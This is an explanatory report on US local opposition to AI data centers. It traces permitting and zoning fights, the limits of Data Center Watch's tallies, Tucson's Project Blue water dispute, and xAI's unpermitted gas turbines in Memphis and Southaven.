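# Local opposition to AI data centers as a political force

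## What a data center needs and who can refuse it

Local opposition to AI data centers is a loose movement of residents, civic groups and local officials in the United States who try to stop, shrink or delay the buildings where companies train and run AI. They complain mostly about local effects such as water use, electricity bills, noise, air pollution, property values and tax breaks. They sometimes win because local authorities make most permitting decisions. Even a White House that supports data centers has limited control over a county board, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first attempt to map the disputes nationally.

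### Inside the building

A data center is a large building full of computer servers, with fiber-optic cables to link them and equipment to cool them. The United States has more than 5,400, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government. An AI data center differs mainly in its chips. It holds graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the heavy mathematics of generative AI.

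Those chips do two jobs. In training, thousands of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to build a model from patterns in enormous amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. One question takes little computing power, but millions of users ask so many that inference also takes a great deal. Buildings used for either job look alike from the outside, and a zoning board that rules on height, noise and distance from houses has little reason to ask what the chips will be used for.

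Neighbors do notice a data center's size, which the industry measures by the power it draws. Scott cites an average of 40 megawatts for American sites in 2025. Very large sites, called hyperscale, typically draw from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year uses as much electricity as 81,000 average homes, so a one-gigawatt campus running the same way would use as much as 810,000.

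A developer needs land and a grid connection, which at this scale often means a new substation and a new high-voltage line. It also needs cooling, and backup generators for power cuts. The amount of water used for cooling varies widely with the design. Scott gives an estimate of 5 million gallons a day for a hyperscale site, as much as a small town uses. Operators promote closed-loop systems that recirculate their water, but critics reply that even efficient cooling can strain local supplies at the scale of a big AI campus (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

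Developers often want a tax break too. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, Scott found that Loudoun County collected $733 million in tax revenue from them in fiscal 2023, a sum few county boards would readily turn down. The state, meanwhile, gave up nearly $1 billion in sales tax. Jobs are a weaker selling point because the studies Scott reviews found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for each permanent one. Thirty-six states subsidize data centers, but only 11 disclose which companies get the money.

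### From a code name to a building site

Developers first scout land through subsidiaries and code names, and ask officials and utilities to keep quiet. When Amazon wanted a site in Haymarket, Virginia, in 2014, the planning documents listed its subsidiary Vadata and called the project "Midwood Center", as Data Center Knowledge reported. No public body decides anything at this stage, but residents can search planning files, request public records, or press their state to restrict the nondisclosure agreements that local officials sign. Some states have begun to restrict these agreements, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Early discovery can be enough to stall a project. Around Edwardsville, Illinois, opposition surfaced while a developer was still surveying land and holding preliminary permit talks, and the plans stalled before anyone filed an application, according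 to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026).

The next step is usually a rezoning, as it was in Catlett, a small community in Fauquier County, Virginia. In 2021 a landowner there applied to rezone 60 acres of industrial land because the county's ordinance did not allow data centers on industrial land. The landowner had a contract to sell to a developer but would not name the developer or its planned tenant. The developer later emerged as Headwaters Site Development, which proposed up to 1.4 million square feet of data centers, Data Center Dynamics reported.

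Whether elected officials can refuse a data center depends on the zoning. Where the zoning already permits one, the owner can build "by right", which means county staff check the plans against the rules and no elected official votes. Where it does not, the county board or city council would have to change the zoning after public hearings, and can refuse. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigns on data centers, made this point to its supporters in *Update on Data Center Development and Transmission Lines in Fauquier* while the Catlett plan was pending. Three local groups organized against the plan, and Headwaters withdrew it on July 18, 2024, before the planning commission held its hearing. The environmental council's *Fauquier County 2025 Updates* (2025) credits public comments for the withdrawal. That is a campaigner's account, though the timing fits. A warehouse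 may now be built on the site.

If Headwaters had continued, the planning commission would have made a recommendation and the elected Board of Supervisors would have decided. Residents tend to pack the first hearing, but the second vote decides the outcome. Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. In San Marcos, Texas, more than 100 residents spoke against a $1.5 billion project, and the city council refused the rezoning 5–2.

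Boards can also end by-right approval. Venable's *Two Northern Virginia Counties Are Tightening Their Data Center Regulations* (2024), a law firm's briefing, reports that Fauquier's supervisors did so in the Vint Hill area. Large buildings there now need a special exception, a permit the board grants case by case. But the Piedmont Environmental Council noted that the supervisors exempted a data center campus already in the queue.

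Catlett never got as far as its power supply, but Plaza 500, a $165 million project in the Bren Mar area of Fairfax County, did. The county planning commission deferred it indefinitely in November 2022. The company filed again in February 2024, and the county board gave it initial approval that September. That would have been enough for most kinds of building, but Plaza 500 also needed the utility, Dominion Energy, to build a substation and transmission lines near homes. Those required approval from Virginia's State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. The neighbors took their objections to the state commission, which had still not ruled by March 2025.

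Every state has a utility commission of this kind. The data center and the utility negotiate a supply contract, often in private, and the commission rules on the resulting investments and prices. Its rulings therefore influence how much of the cost other ratepayers bear. Residents can testify or join the case as a formal party, though joining takes a lawyer and time. Georgia is among the minority of states where residents can vote the commissioners out.

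State agencies usually issue the environmental permits. Diesel backup generators need air permits, as do the gas turbines that some developers now install to avoid waiting for the grid, and heavy water use may need a permit as well. The agency decides whether the equipment meets the legal limits, and gives little weight to whether the town wants it. A public comment that finds a mistake in the application is therefore more useful than many that express dismay. Residents who lose can go to court.

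The tax break may involve different people. State legislatures write the general exemptions, and counties or local development agencies add their own. New officials can reopen these deals. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a tax abatement in December 2023, shortly after voters had elected a new board. The new board took office and voted to renegotiate.

Once a developer has its approvals, opponents can still go to court or vote officials out, but they have little time. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). After that, residents are mostly arguing about noise limits. In Warrenton, also in Fauquier County, town staff approved the site plan for an Amazon data center in April 2024. By the end of that year, every council member who had backed the project and faced re-election had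 lost, and a court then ordered a delay of at least a year. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials over a $100 million project in June 2023, and the new board canceled it the next month.

### From Haymarket to 49 states

The Haymarket project of 2014 started the longest of the early fights. "Nobody knew that Amazon was coming," a resident named Elena Schlossberg said in WTOP's *Why plans for a Haymarket data center have residents on edge* (2014). Zoning already allowed the data center by right, so she and her neighbors had no rezoning to oppose, and they fought the power line instead. Dominion wanted to run it overhead, past their homes. The possible routes ranged in cost from $51 million to $166.7 million, according to Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia policy blog. Schlossberg's group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, called the line a "very expensive extension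 cord" for Amazon. Potomac Local's *Prince William vows to fight SCC over power line route* (2017) reported that Dominion itself estimated the data center would use 97% of the line's electricity.

The dispute over the Haymarket power line took four years to settle. Dominion agreed to bury three miles of the line, and the coalition dropped its legal challenges, according to Data Center Frontier's *Settlement Ends Dispute over Haymarket Data Center Power Lines*. Schlossberg counted the settlement as a win, and it was one for the people who would have lived under the towers, though Amazon also got its electricity.

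A far larger fight followed in the same county over the Prince William Digital Gateway, a proposed data center campus on more than 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield. In November 2022, at the end of a 14-hour meeting, the county supervisors voted 5–2 to change the land-use plan in its favor. Opponents then worked to replace supervisors, and by mid-2023 they had begun to succeed, GlobeSt (2023) reported. The outgoing board passed the rezoning anyway, 4–3, in December 2023. In March 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals found that vote void because of improper public notice, according to the American Battlefield Trust, one of the groups that sued. The Trust expected the developers to appeal.

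By then, Schlossberg's coalition had joined with the Sierra Club, the Piedmont Environmental Council and others in the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition (Route Fifty, *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide*, 2025). One Virginia organizer told OPB that she was getting calls from Oregon, Missouri, Indiana, Maryland and Georgia (*Virginia is for … data centers?*, 2025).

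Developers helped spread the movement by moving into rural counties that had never seen a large data center. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, says in *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) that hearings in such places are more heated and harder for local politicians to manage. Sometimes a rumor of a project was enough to start people organizing. A June 2026 poll found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes. Some towns now act before a project is even rumored, as Harpersville, Alabama, did in August 2026, when it adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal because developers had approached its neighbors.

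### What the tallies measure

Nearly every account of the movement's strength relies on figures from Data Center Watch, which looks for disputes in local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| All of 2025 | dozens | $156 billion | 396 in 42 states |
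| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

The 2025 total comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which gives $152 billion elsewhere on the same page. The early 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the spring figures from TechSpot, and the count of 396 groups from Rogelberg. The amounts in the dollar column can't be added together because the first report and the 2025 total both cover the first three months of 2025.

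The totals fluctuate because a few very large projects dominate them. The second quarter of 2025 accounts for $98 billion of that year's $156 billion. The drop in the spring of 2026 may therefore mean less than it seems to. But the number of groups, which had doubled over the winter, barely changed that spring, and that is harder to attribute to a few large projects.

"Blocked or delayed" also covers different outcomes. Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when an authority has refused it or the developer has withdrawn it in response to local opposition, and delayed when opposition has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. In the first report, only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. One project west of Phoenix accounted for $14 billion of that. Its developer, Tract, announced a similar project nearby three months after withdrawing, this time with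 the mayor's support. The Digital Gateway accounted for more than half of the delayed money. The delayed list also includes a data center in Santa Clara, California, that won approval after a five-month wait.

The dollar values are mostly what developers announced, and some of the "lost" investment would probably never have happened even without opposition. At the end of 2025, only 33% of the disclosed American pipeline, measured by power capacity, was under active development, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that the American Public Power Association published. The total also leaves some investment out, because three of the first report's 16 projects had no public price and added nothing to it.

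Data Center Watch's dollar totals also don't separate the effect of protest from that of other factors. Its first report warns that blaming opposition alone for delays "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since grid connections, incentives and the market matter too. For example, when a developer withdrew a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, in early 2026, it cited changes to the zoning ordinance, but residents had also been protesting and petitioning against the project for months.

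Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a firm that does research for AI and technology companies. The consulting firm Exponent (2025) noted that Data Center Watch compiled its first report with a mixture of language models and human analysts. It sells its detailed reports, so it has some interest in political risk looking large. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, and anyone can check the first report because it names every project and links to local coverage. The free summaries of later reports give only totals, which deserve more caution.

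Another tracker, Relae, counted only cancellations. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae also estimated their value at $64 billion, but its figure covers only canceled projects. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

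## Tucson: the fight over Project Blue and water

The Tucson City Council voted unanimously on August 6, 2025, to end negotiations over Project Blue, which made it a blocked project by Data Center Watch's definition. Sixteen months later, however, contractors have cleared the site and drilled wells. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The vote still changed the project. Beale switched to a cooling method that needs a small fraction of the water, and Amazon, the intended tenant, dropped out.

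### Two years under a code name

The county owned the site, 290 acres of desert near the Pima County Fairgrounds, just outside Tucson's city limits. In 2023 the county's procurement director signed a nondisclosure agreement that named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, as the company behind the data center. Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site, obtained the agreement through a records request. The county had promised to keep Amazon's name secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. It had also promised to give the company ten days' warning of any public records request for the name, so that the company could go to court.

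County staff negotiated the sale in private until early 2025, according to the *Special Action Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit later filed by opponents. They say the deal provided for a campus of 2.25 million square feet and a price of $20,875,000. The city had also signed a confidentiality agreement. City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, a web page published after the plan became public, defended such agreements as necessary to compete for employers but conceded that this one had left a "communication void".

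On June 17, 2025, the county supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone the land and sell it to Beale. Arizona Luminaria reported that they had heard a presentation promising 180 permanent jobs and lower electricity costs for everyone in the area. In July, its reporters found a 2023 county memo that named Amazon.

### Why Beale wanted to be in the city

The sale was supposed to depend on Tucson annexing the land. Beale wanted the annexation because its design needed a lot of water, and the city's utility, Tucson Water, had it.

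Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, and a data center has to get that heat outdoors. The cheapest way to do this in a dry climate is evaporative cooling. Warm water from the building runs through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates and drain some of the rest as salts build up in it. Evaporation works best in dry air, so the method is most attractive where water is scarce.

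A closed loop is a sealed set of pipes that circulates the same water between the servers and the outside of the building. The term causes confusion because it describes only the indoor half of the cooling system. If the loop releases its heat through an evaporative tower, the site still uses plenty of water. With air cooling, fans instead blow outside air across coils, as in a car radiator, usually with chillers to help on hot days. This method loses almost no water, but the fans and chillers need more electricity, most of all on hot Tucson afternoons.

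Beale first planned to cool the data centers by evaporating water. It would have used drinking water for up to two years and then reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater that cities mostly use for irrigation. Beale offered to pay about $100 million for an 18-mile pipeline and a 30-acre basin for returning water to the aquifer, and to give both to the city. It also promised to be "water positive", meaning that it would replace more water than it consumed, either through its own projects or by paying Tucson Water a charge, which the city put at about $750 an acre-foot.

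The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025) projected that the main site would use 870 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year when fully built and a second site 1,040, for a total of 1,910. An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 326,000 gallons. According to the Arizona Daily Star, one acre-foot serves four Tucson-area households for a year, so the two sites would have used as much water as 7,640 households. That is about 1.7 million gallons a day, a third of the 5 million sometimes given for a hyperscale site.

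The two sides preferred different measures of Project Blue's water use, all of them correct. The project's 1,910 acre-feet a year would have been 6% of the roughly 32,000 acre-feet of reclaimed water the city had available and, according to the city, no more than 1% of all Tucson Water's supplies. But existing customers took only 11,000 to 14,000 acre-feet of the reclaimed water, so Project Blue would have increased deliveries by 14% to 17%. It would also have been Tucson Water's largest single customer.

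On these figures, the project would not have left households short of water. The unused reclaimed water was going into the aquifer or the Santa Cruz River, and the city expected to have enough left for its river habitat projects. But the replacement charge was small, at about $1.4 million a year for 1,910 acre-feet, compared with $3.6 billion for the project's first phase alone. Critics doubted that the city could enforce the water promises.

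### The vote

Opponents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed the city's information meetings. About 800 people came to one and more than 1,000 to another on August 4, two days before the vote. Most speakers opposed the project, though the building trades wanted the work.

The council members gave several reasons for voting no besides water. Paul Cunningham said he worried most about power. Tucson has no city-owned electric utility, so he saw no guarantee that other customers wouldn't pay for part of the new supply. Lane Santa Cruz objected to putting a giant data center in a desert, and to city staff bringing the plan forward just before the summer recess. Nikki Lee said it was unfair to put "the burden on our communities to advance the AI race". Tim Thomure, the city manager, had spent weeks telling residents that the reclaimed supply was adequate. After the vote, he said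 that whether Tucson Water *could* serve the project had always been a separate question from whether it *should*, and that the council had made the right call on the second.

According to Lee, Beale had warned that it would build in the area with or without the city. The warning, which the coalition called intimidation, proved accurate.

### What the city could not refuse

Tucson Electric Power had already signed a supply contract on July 22, two weeks before the council voted, according to This Is Tucson. On August 25, the company and Beale asked the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's elected utility regulator, to approve the deal, Arizona Luminaria reported.

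In September, Beale told the county that it would switch to a closed loop with air cooling and no longer need the city's water, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Three unnamed sources later told the paper that Amazon had left because its operations weren't compatible with air cooling, and that Beale was talking to Meta instead. Beale had never acknowledged Amazon as its tenant. County supervisor Matt Heinz confirmed Amazon's departure on the record in KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*, but the reason still comes only from the unnamed sources.

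The commission approved the power contract 4–1 on December 3, 2025. The utility must serve any customer in its territory, and Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson argued that refusing the contract would have left the data center on ordinary rates, with fewer protections for other customers. Those protections include minimum monthly bills, termination fees and a requirement that the developer pay for lines serving only its own campus (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025). Rachel Walden, who dissented, favors data centers but thought the terms were too weak.

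The county's purchase contract allowed the land sale to go ahead without annexation after a 180-day review. On December 16 the supervisors voted 3–2 for an agreement setting out Beale's promises, and the sale proceeded. The agreement limits the site's continuing water use to domestic needs such as bathrooms and kitchens. It also commits Beale to "commercially reasonable efforts" to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, and to $15 million in community donations, Arizona Luminaria reported. Supervisor Andrés Cano called it a "press release with an exit door". In *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project*, the board's chair, Rex Scott (2025), replied in effect that the city's refusal had left the county to secure those promises by itself. He also noted that the power contract covers only the first of three phases. Each later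 phase needs a new contract, so opponents will get at least two more hearings.

Project Blue now lacked only a water source, which it could get under state law. Arizona has restricted new groundwater pumping in its most overdrawn areas since 1980, but it let existing users keep their rights. Some of those rights can be sold separately from the land and, with state approval, used at a new well in the same area. According to the law firm Gammage & Burnham, the state approved two wells for Project Blue based on three such rights, totaling about 96.5 acre-feet a year. State reviewers found no effect on neighboring wells.

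The change is good for the desert because the site will use less water, even though it will now pump groundwater instead of taking the treated wastewater the city had offered.

| Plan for the site | Acre-feet a year | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled, both sites fully built | 1,910 | 7,640 |
| Water-cooled, main site fully built | 870 | 3,480 |
| Water-cooled, main site, first phase | 440 | 1,760 |
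| Air-cooled, permitted limit | 96.5 | 386 |
| Air-cooled, Beale's estimate | 17 to 22 | about 70 to 90 |

The last row uses Beale's estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, which the Arizona Daily Star reported. Filling the loop takes another 1 to 3 million gallons, or 3 to 9 acre-feet, and manufacturers recommend refilling it every five to ten years. The estimate comes from a developer, and the permit allows more than four times as much. But even the permitted limit is less than a quarter of what the first phase alone would have used under the old plan.

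Construction began in April 2026 and caused another water dispute. The contractor trucked in drinking water from a city meter to keep dust down, and Thomure demanded that Beale replace the two acre-feet used. After the city took the meter away, county inspectors cited the contractor for dust, which the contractor blamed on losing the meter. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reported that a local recycling and green waste business stopped supplying the site in July after a public backlash.

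Opponents also went to court. In January 2026 members of the coalition asked a judge to void the rezoning because the county had not told the public how far its plans had gone, according to Arizona Luminaria. A defect in public notice undid the Digital Gateway rezoning in Virginia. In February Attorney General Kris Mayes appealed the commission's approval of the power contract, arguing in *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval* that it lets the utility and Beale set rates between themselves. Neither case had stopped the work by December 2026. Beale's first phase is running late, since the city's fact sheet had said it might open as early as 2027.

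The more lasting local result may be changes in procedure. The county must now publish a company's name before any vote on its project, and supervisors can request reports on matters such as the project's water use, energy use and alternatives. Arizona Luminaria traces these policies to the Project Blue uproar. Tucson now requires large water users to apply for service and show how they will conserve water.

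### The water at the power plant

Air cooling uses less water but more electricity. Beale says the campus as a whole won't draw more electricity than before, but more of it will go to cooling and less to computing, according to the Arizona Daily Star. If so, whoever rents the building will be able to run fewer chips.

Most power plants use water as well. Coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to turn turbines and often cool the steam by evaporating more water. A modern gas plant with cooling towers consumes very roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, according to reviews by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, while wind turbines and solar panels consume almost none.

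The first phase of Project Blue is to draw 286 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use about 2.5 million megawatt-hours. If gas plants of that kind supplied all of it, they would consume about 500 million gallons of water, or 1,500 acre-feet, around 70 times Beale's upper estimate for the site itself. The actual figure would be lower, because no data center runs at full power all year and Tucson Electric Power also has wind and solar. Even so, generating the electricity would use more water than the site, and a promise about the cooling system doesn't cover that water.

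The switch to air cooling lowered the project's total water use, including water used at power plants, because the old water-cooled design would have needed the same electricity. How much smaller the total is depends on which plants run. The utility told regulators that it plans no generation for this customer beyond what was already in its 2023 plan, and Beale intends to buy renewable energy credits, the Arizona Corporation Commission reported. Credits help pay for clean power, but they don't determine which plants run at a given time. The plants may also draw on a different river or aquifer from Tucson's, so people disagree about whether to count their water at all.

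### Do data centers drain local water?

Data centers account for a small share of national water use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated in 2024 that American data centers had consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity had consumed another 211 billion. The whole country withdrew about 322 billion gallons *a day* in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. A year of on-site use therefore equals less than two hours of national withdrawals, or about 17 hours with power generation included. This comparison somewhat understates the industry's share, because much of the water withdrawn nationally returns to rivers, while the data center figures count only water that doesn't. But the 211 billion gallons include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, most of which would happen anyway. The industry has also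 grown a great deal since 2023. The laboratory expected hyperscale sites alone to consume 16 to 33 billion gallons on site in 2028.

Andy Masley, a blogger who also writes about AI safety, has made the fullest case that the public is wrong about data centers' water use. In *The AI water issue is fake* (2025), he argued that reporters cite large numbers of gallons without comparing them to anything, though farms and golf courses use far more. He also said he could find no American community whose households had lost water because of a data center's normal operation. He criticized a 2025 *New York Times* headline, "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door", about a couple in Newton County, Georgia, who had trouble with their private well after construction started nearby. The data center's water use did not cause the problem. The construction may have, though Meta denied responsibility.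 Masley also found that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) mixed up units and so overstated a planned Google site's water use in Chile, relative to the local population's, by a factor of about a thousand. Hao acknowledged the error.

Some campaign material has the same weakness. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for opponents by a research group critical of the industry, says that a single data center consumes as much water as a city of 50,000 people. It cites a 2022 web post by Sensorex, a company that makes water sensors. The figure is conceivable for a very large site that uses evaporative cooling, but it doesn't represent a typical data center and is badly wrong for Project Blue as now designed.

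AI Now makes two better arguments. The first is that published figures are probably too low because they rarely count the water used for construction and to generate electricity. The Tucson figures support this for electricity. The second is that "water positive" pledges pay for projects elsewhere and leave stressed aquifers as they were. This applies less to Tucson's draft agreement, which required replacement projects to be in watersheds connected to the city's own supply. Another weakness in Masley's argument is that national averages reveal little about the effect on a small utility. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used 29% of the city's water in 2021, a figure that became public only after the city had sued to keep it from a newspaper. Annual averages also hide demand on the hottest days, when both evaporative cooling and other customers need the most water.

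Data centers strain water supplies where a large site with evaporative cooling depends on a small or shrinking source, but such strain is hard to find elsewhere. Arizona is a mixed case. The Colorado River ran low enough in 2026 to force deep cuts on the state, and many residents suspected data centers. Researchers told Tucson Weekly for *'No Extra Water'* (2026) that data centers were not to blame for now, though the researchers could not easily establish how much water each site used. Local water use may fall where a data center replaces a farm. The mayor of Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, told the Arizona Daily Star that farms there use 4 to 5 acre-feet of water per acre a year, and gave an "absolute guess" of 1.5 for a data center.

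Limits on water use do not always overcome local opposition. In Pinal County, between Tucson and Phoenix, the developer of the La Osa Energy Center cut its plan from as many as 59 data center buildings to 11 and offered to cap its fresh water use at 600 acre-feet a year, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Opponents still objected to the demand on a stressed aquifer, the noise, the gas plant and the loss of open desert. The county supervisors rejected the rezoning 4–1 on August 26, 2026.

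## Memphis and Southaven: opposition to xAI's sites

In June 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began turning a vacant Electrolux appliance factory into a data center named Colossus. It finished around October, according to *Musk Mucking Up Memphis*, an article from a University of North Carolina law journal. Musk has said that a new building could have taken up to two years, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The factory stood in an industrial park, so xAI needed no rezoning. This left residents of South Memphis without a rezoning vote to organize around, unlike residents of Tucson, who had seven weeks to organize against Project Blue between the county's rezoning and the city council's vote.

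Colossus became one of the few campuses where companies train frontier models. xAI uses it to train the models behind its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, though its name in the lawsuits is still xAI.

### Power on trailers

The first Colossus draws about 150 megawatts, more than the local grid could deliver on xAI's schedule. A new substation or high-voltage line can take years to build, so xAI rented gas turbines that arrive on trailers and need little more than a gas pipeline.

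A gas turbine works like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft, which turns a generator. By November 2026, xAI had installed eight retired jet engines, rebuilt as generators, in Mississippi, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*. The trailer-mounted turbines are only loosely "portable", since each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

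These machines waste fuel because they release exhaust heat that a modern power plant would use to make more electricity. But opening sooner is worth far more to an AI company than saving gas. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, opening a 150-megawatt site one year early would bring in at least $1.5 billion.

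Exhaust from the gas turbines reaches people who live nearby. The flame in a turbine is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Turbines also emit fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Operators can reduce nitrogen oxides by injecting purified water to cool the flame. A more effective method adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

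### When a turbine needs a permit

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a "major" source of pollution. For most kinds of plant, that means one that can emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, though the threshold is 100 tons for certain listed kinds. The company must use the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on local air. The process takes months and includes a public comment period.

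xAI argued that a turbine on a trailer is a "mobile source", which needs no permit if it stays for less than a year. Frank Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Musk in a letter that this reading was "clearly wrong", since the category mostly covers vehicles and engines that propel equipment. His best evidence was a January 2026 rule in which the Trump administration's own Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it regulates combustion turbines as stationary sources even when they are portable.

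### Fifteen turbines in Memphis

The first Colossus eventually had 35 turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, said the turbines were exempt but did not say which exemption applied, according to Pallone. xAI applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025.

By then xAI faced organized opposition. KeShaun Pearson, who grew up nearby with severe allergies, led Memphis Community Against Pollution. His group joined the local Sierra Club, the environmental justice group Young, Gifted & Green, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, in pressing the county to act. A photograph in *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (Goldman, 2026) shows demonstrators rallying outside a high school before a public comment meeting that April.

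The county granted the permit on July 2, 2025. The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green appealed. In December the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss their appeal as moot, which left the permit in place, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline of the dispute.

xAI did remove the rest of the Memphis turbines. Opponents can claim some of the credit, since their complaints had made the unpermitted machines a public issue, but grid power was also reaching the site. The Greater Memphis Chamber had announced in May 2025 that a new substation would let xAI take out about half of them. In any case, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Gaffney that the turbines disappeared from Memphis around the time that similar ones began to appear in Mississippi.

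### Across the state line

xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is in Whitehaven, a neighborhood on the southern edge of Memphis. Its power plant is just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator was in charge. On July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it would treat the turbines as mobile sources if each one stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first arrived three days later.

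Nobody had set a limit on how many temporary turbines xAI could bring. A consultant for the company told the state in August 2025 that it planned to bring 16. xAI had 27 by early January and kept adding more. In May 2026 the department said that xAI did not have to give notice when it added turbines. Asked about a maximum, the department said it was "evaluating the situation", according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

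By mid-July the site had 69 generators with a combined capacity of 1,776 megawatts, which made it one of the largest power plants in Mississippi. The full list appears in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement that the state and xAI's subsidiary signed on July 30.

| When xAI added them | Turbines | Megawatts | Pollution control | Must stop by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
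| August 2025 | 11 | 290 | Water | August 2026 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 55 | Water | December 17, 2026 |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 14 | 231 | Catalysts | December 31, 2026 |
| March to June 2026 | 33 | 930 | Water | March to June 2027 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 270 | Water | July 2027 |

Only 13% of the capacity had the stronger controls.

At least one family lives across the road from the plant. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pearson told Gaffney that companies treat such places as "the path of least resistance". In Southaven, residents often complain first about the noise. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, said the noise keeps her children awake, and Gaffney found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. Logsdon and two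 other residents sued for damages in June 2026.

Southaven's mayor expected the project to bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in revenue for the city, county and schools. "It's hard for any community to just say no," George Payne, an alderman, told Gaffney. Another alderman, William Jerome, had signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before xAI announced the project. He accepted the company's legal position: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

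xAI applied for an ordinary permit for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Nobody spoke in favor at the public hearing in February 2026, according to *Primary documents*. The state permit board approved it unanimously on March 10. The NAACP (2026) complained that the board had met on an election day, nearly three hours' drive from Southaven. The permit requires stronger controls than most of xAI's temporary turbines have, and regular modeling to show that the plant meets air quality standards. Environmental groups are challenging the permit.

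### What people know about the air

Most of the pollution figures in this dispute are calculated from a turbine's emission rate, assuming that it runs at full power all year. The result is used to decide who legally needs a permit, but it is the maximum a plant could emit. On this basis, the NAACP's lawyers estimated that the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year (Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*). They estimated that the later, larger fleet could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

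Actual emissions are lower than the theoretical maximum, because turbines stop for maintenance and some serve as spares. But the 27 turbines would emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides even if they ran only 15% of the time. Pallone's letter also cites an analysis that ranks the site as the largest emitter of nitrogen oxides in Mississippi, Tennessee and Arkansas. That claim is weaker, because it depends on whether the analysis used theoretical maximums for the other plants too.

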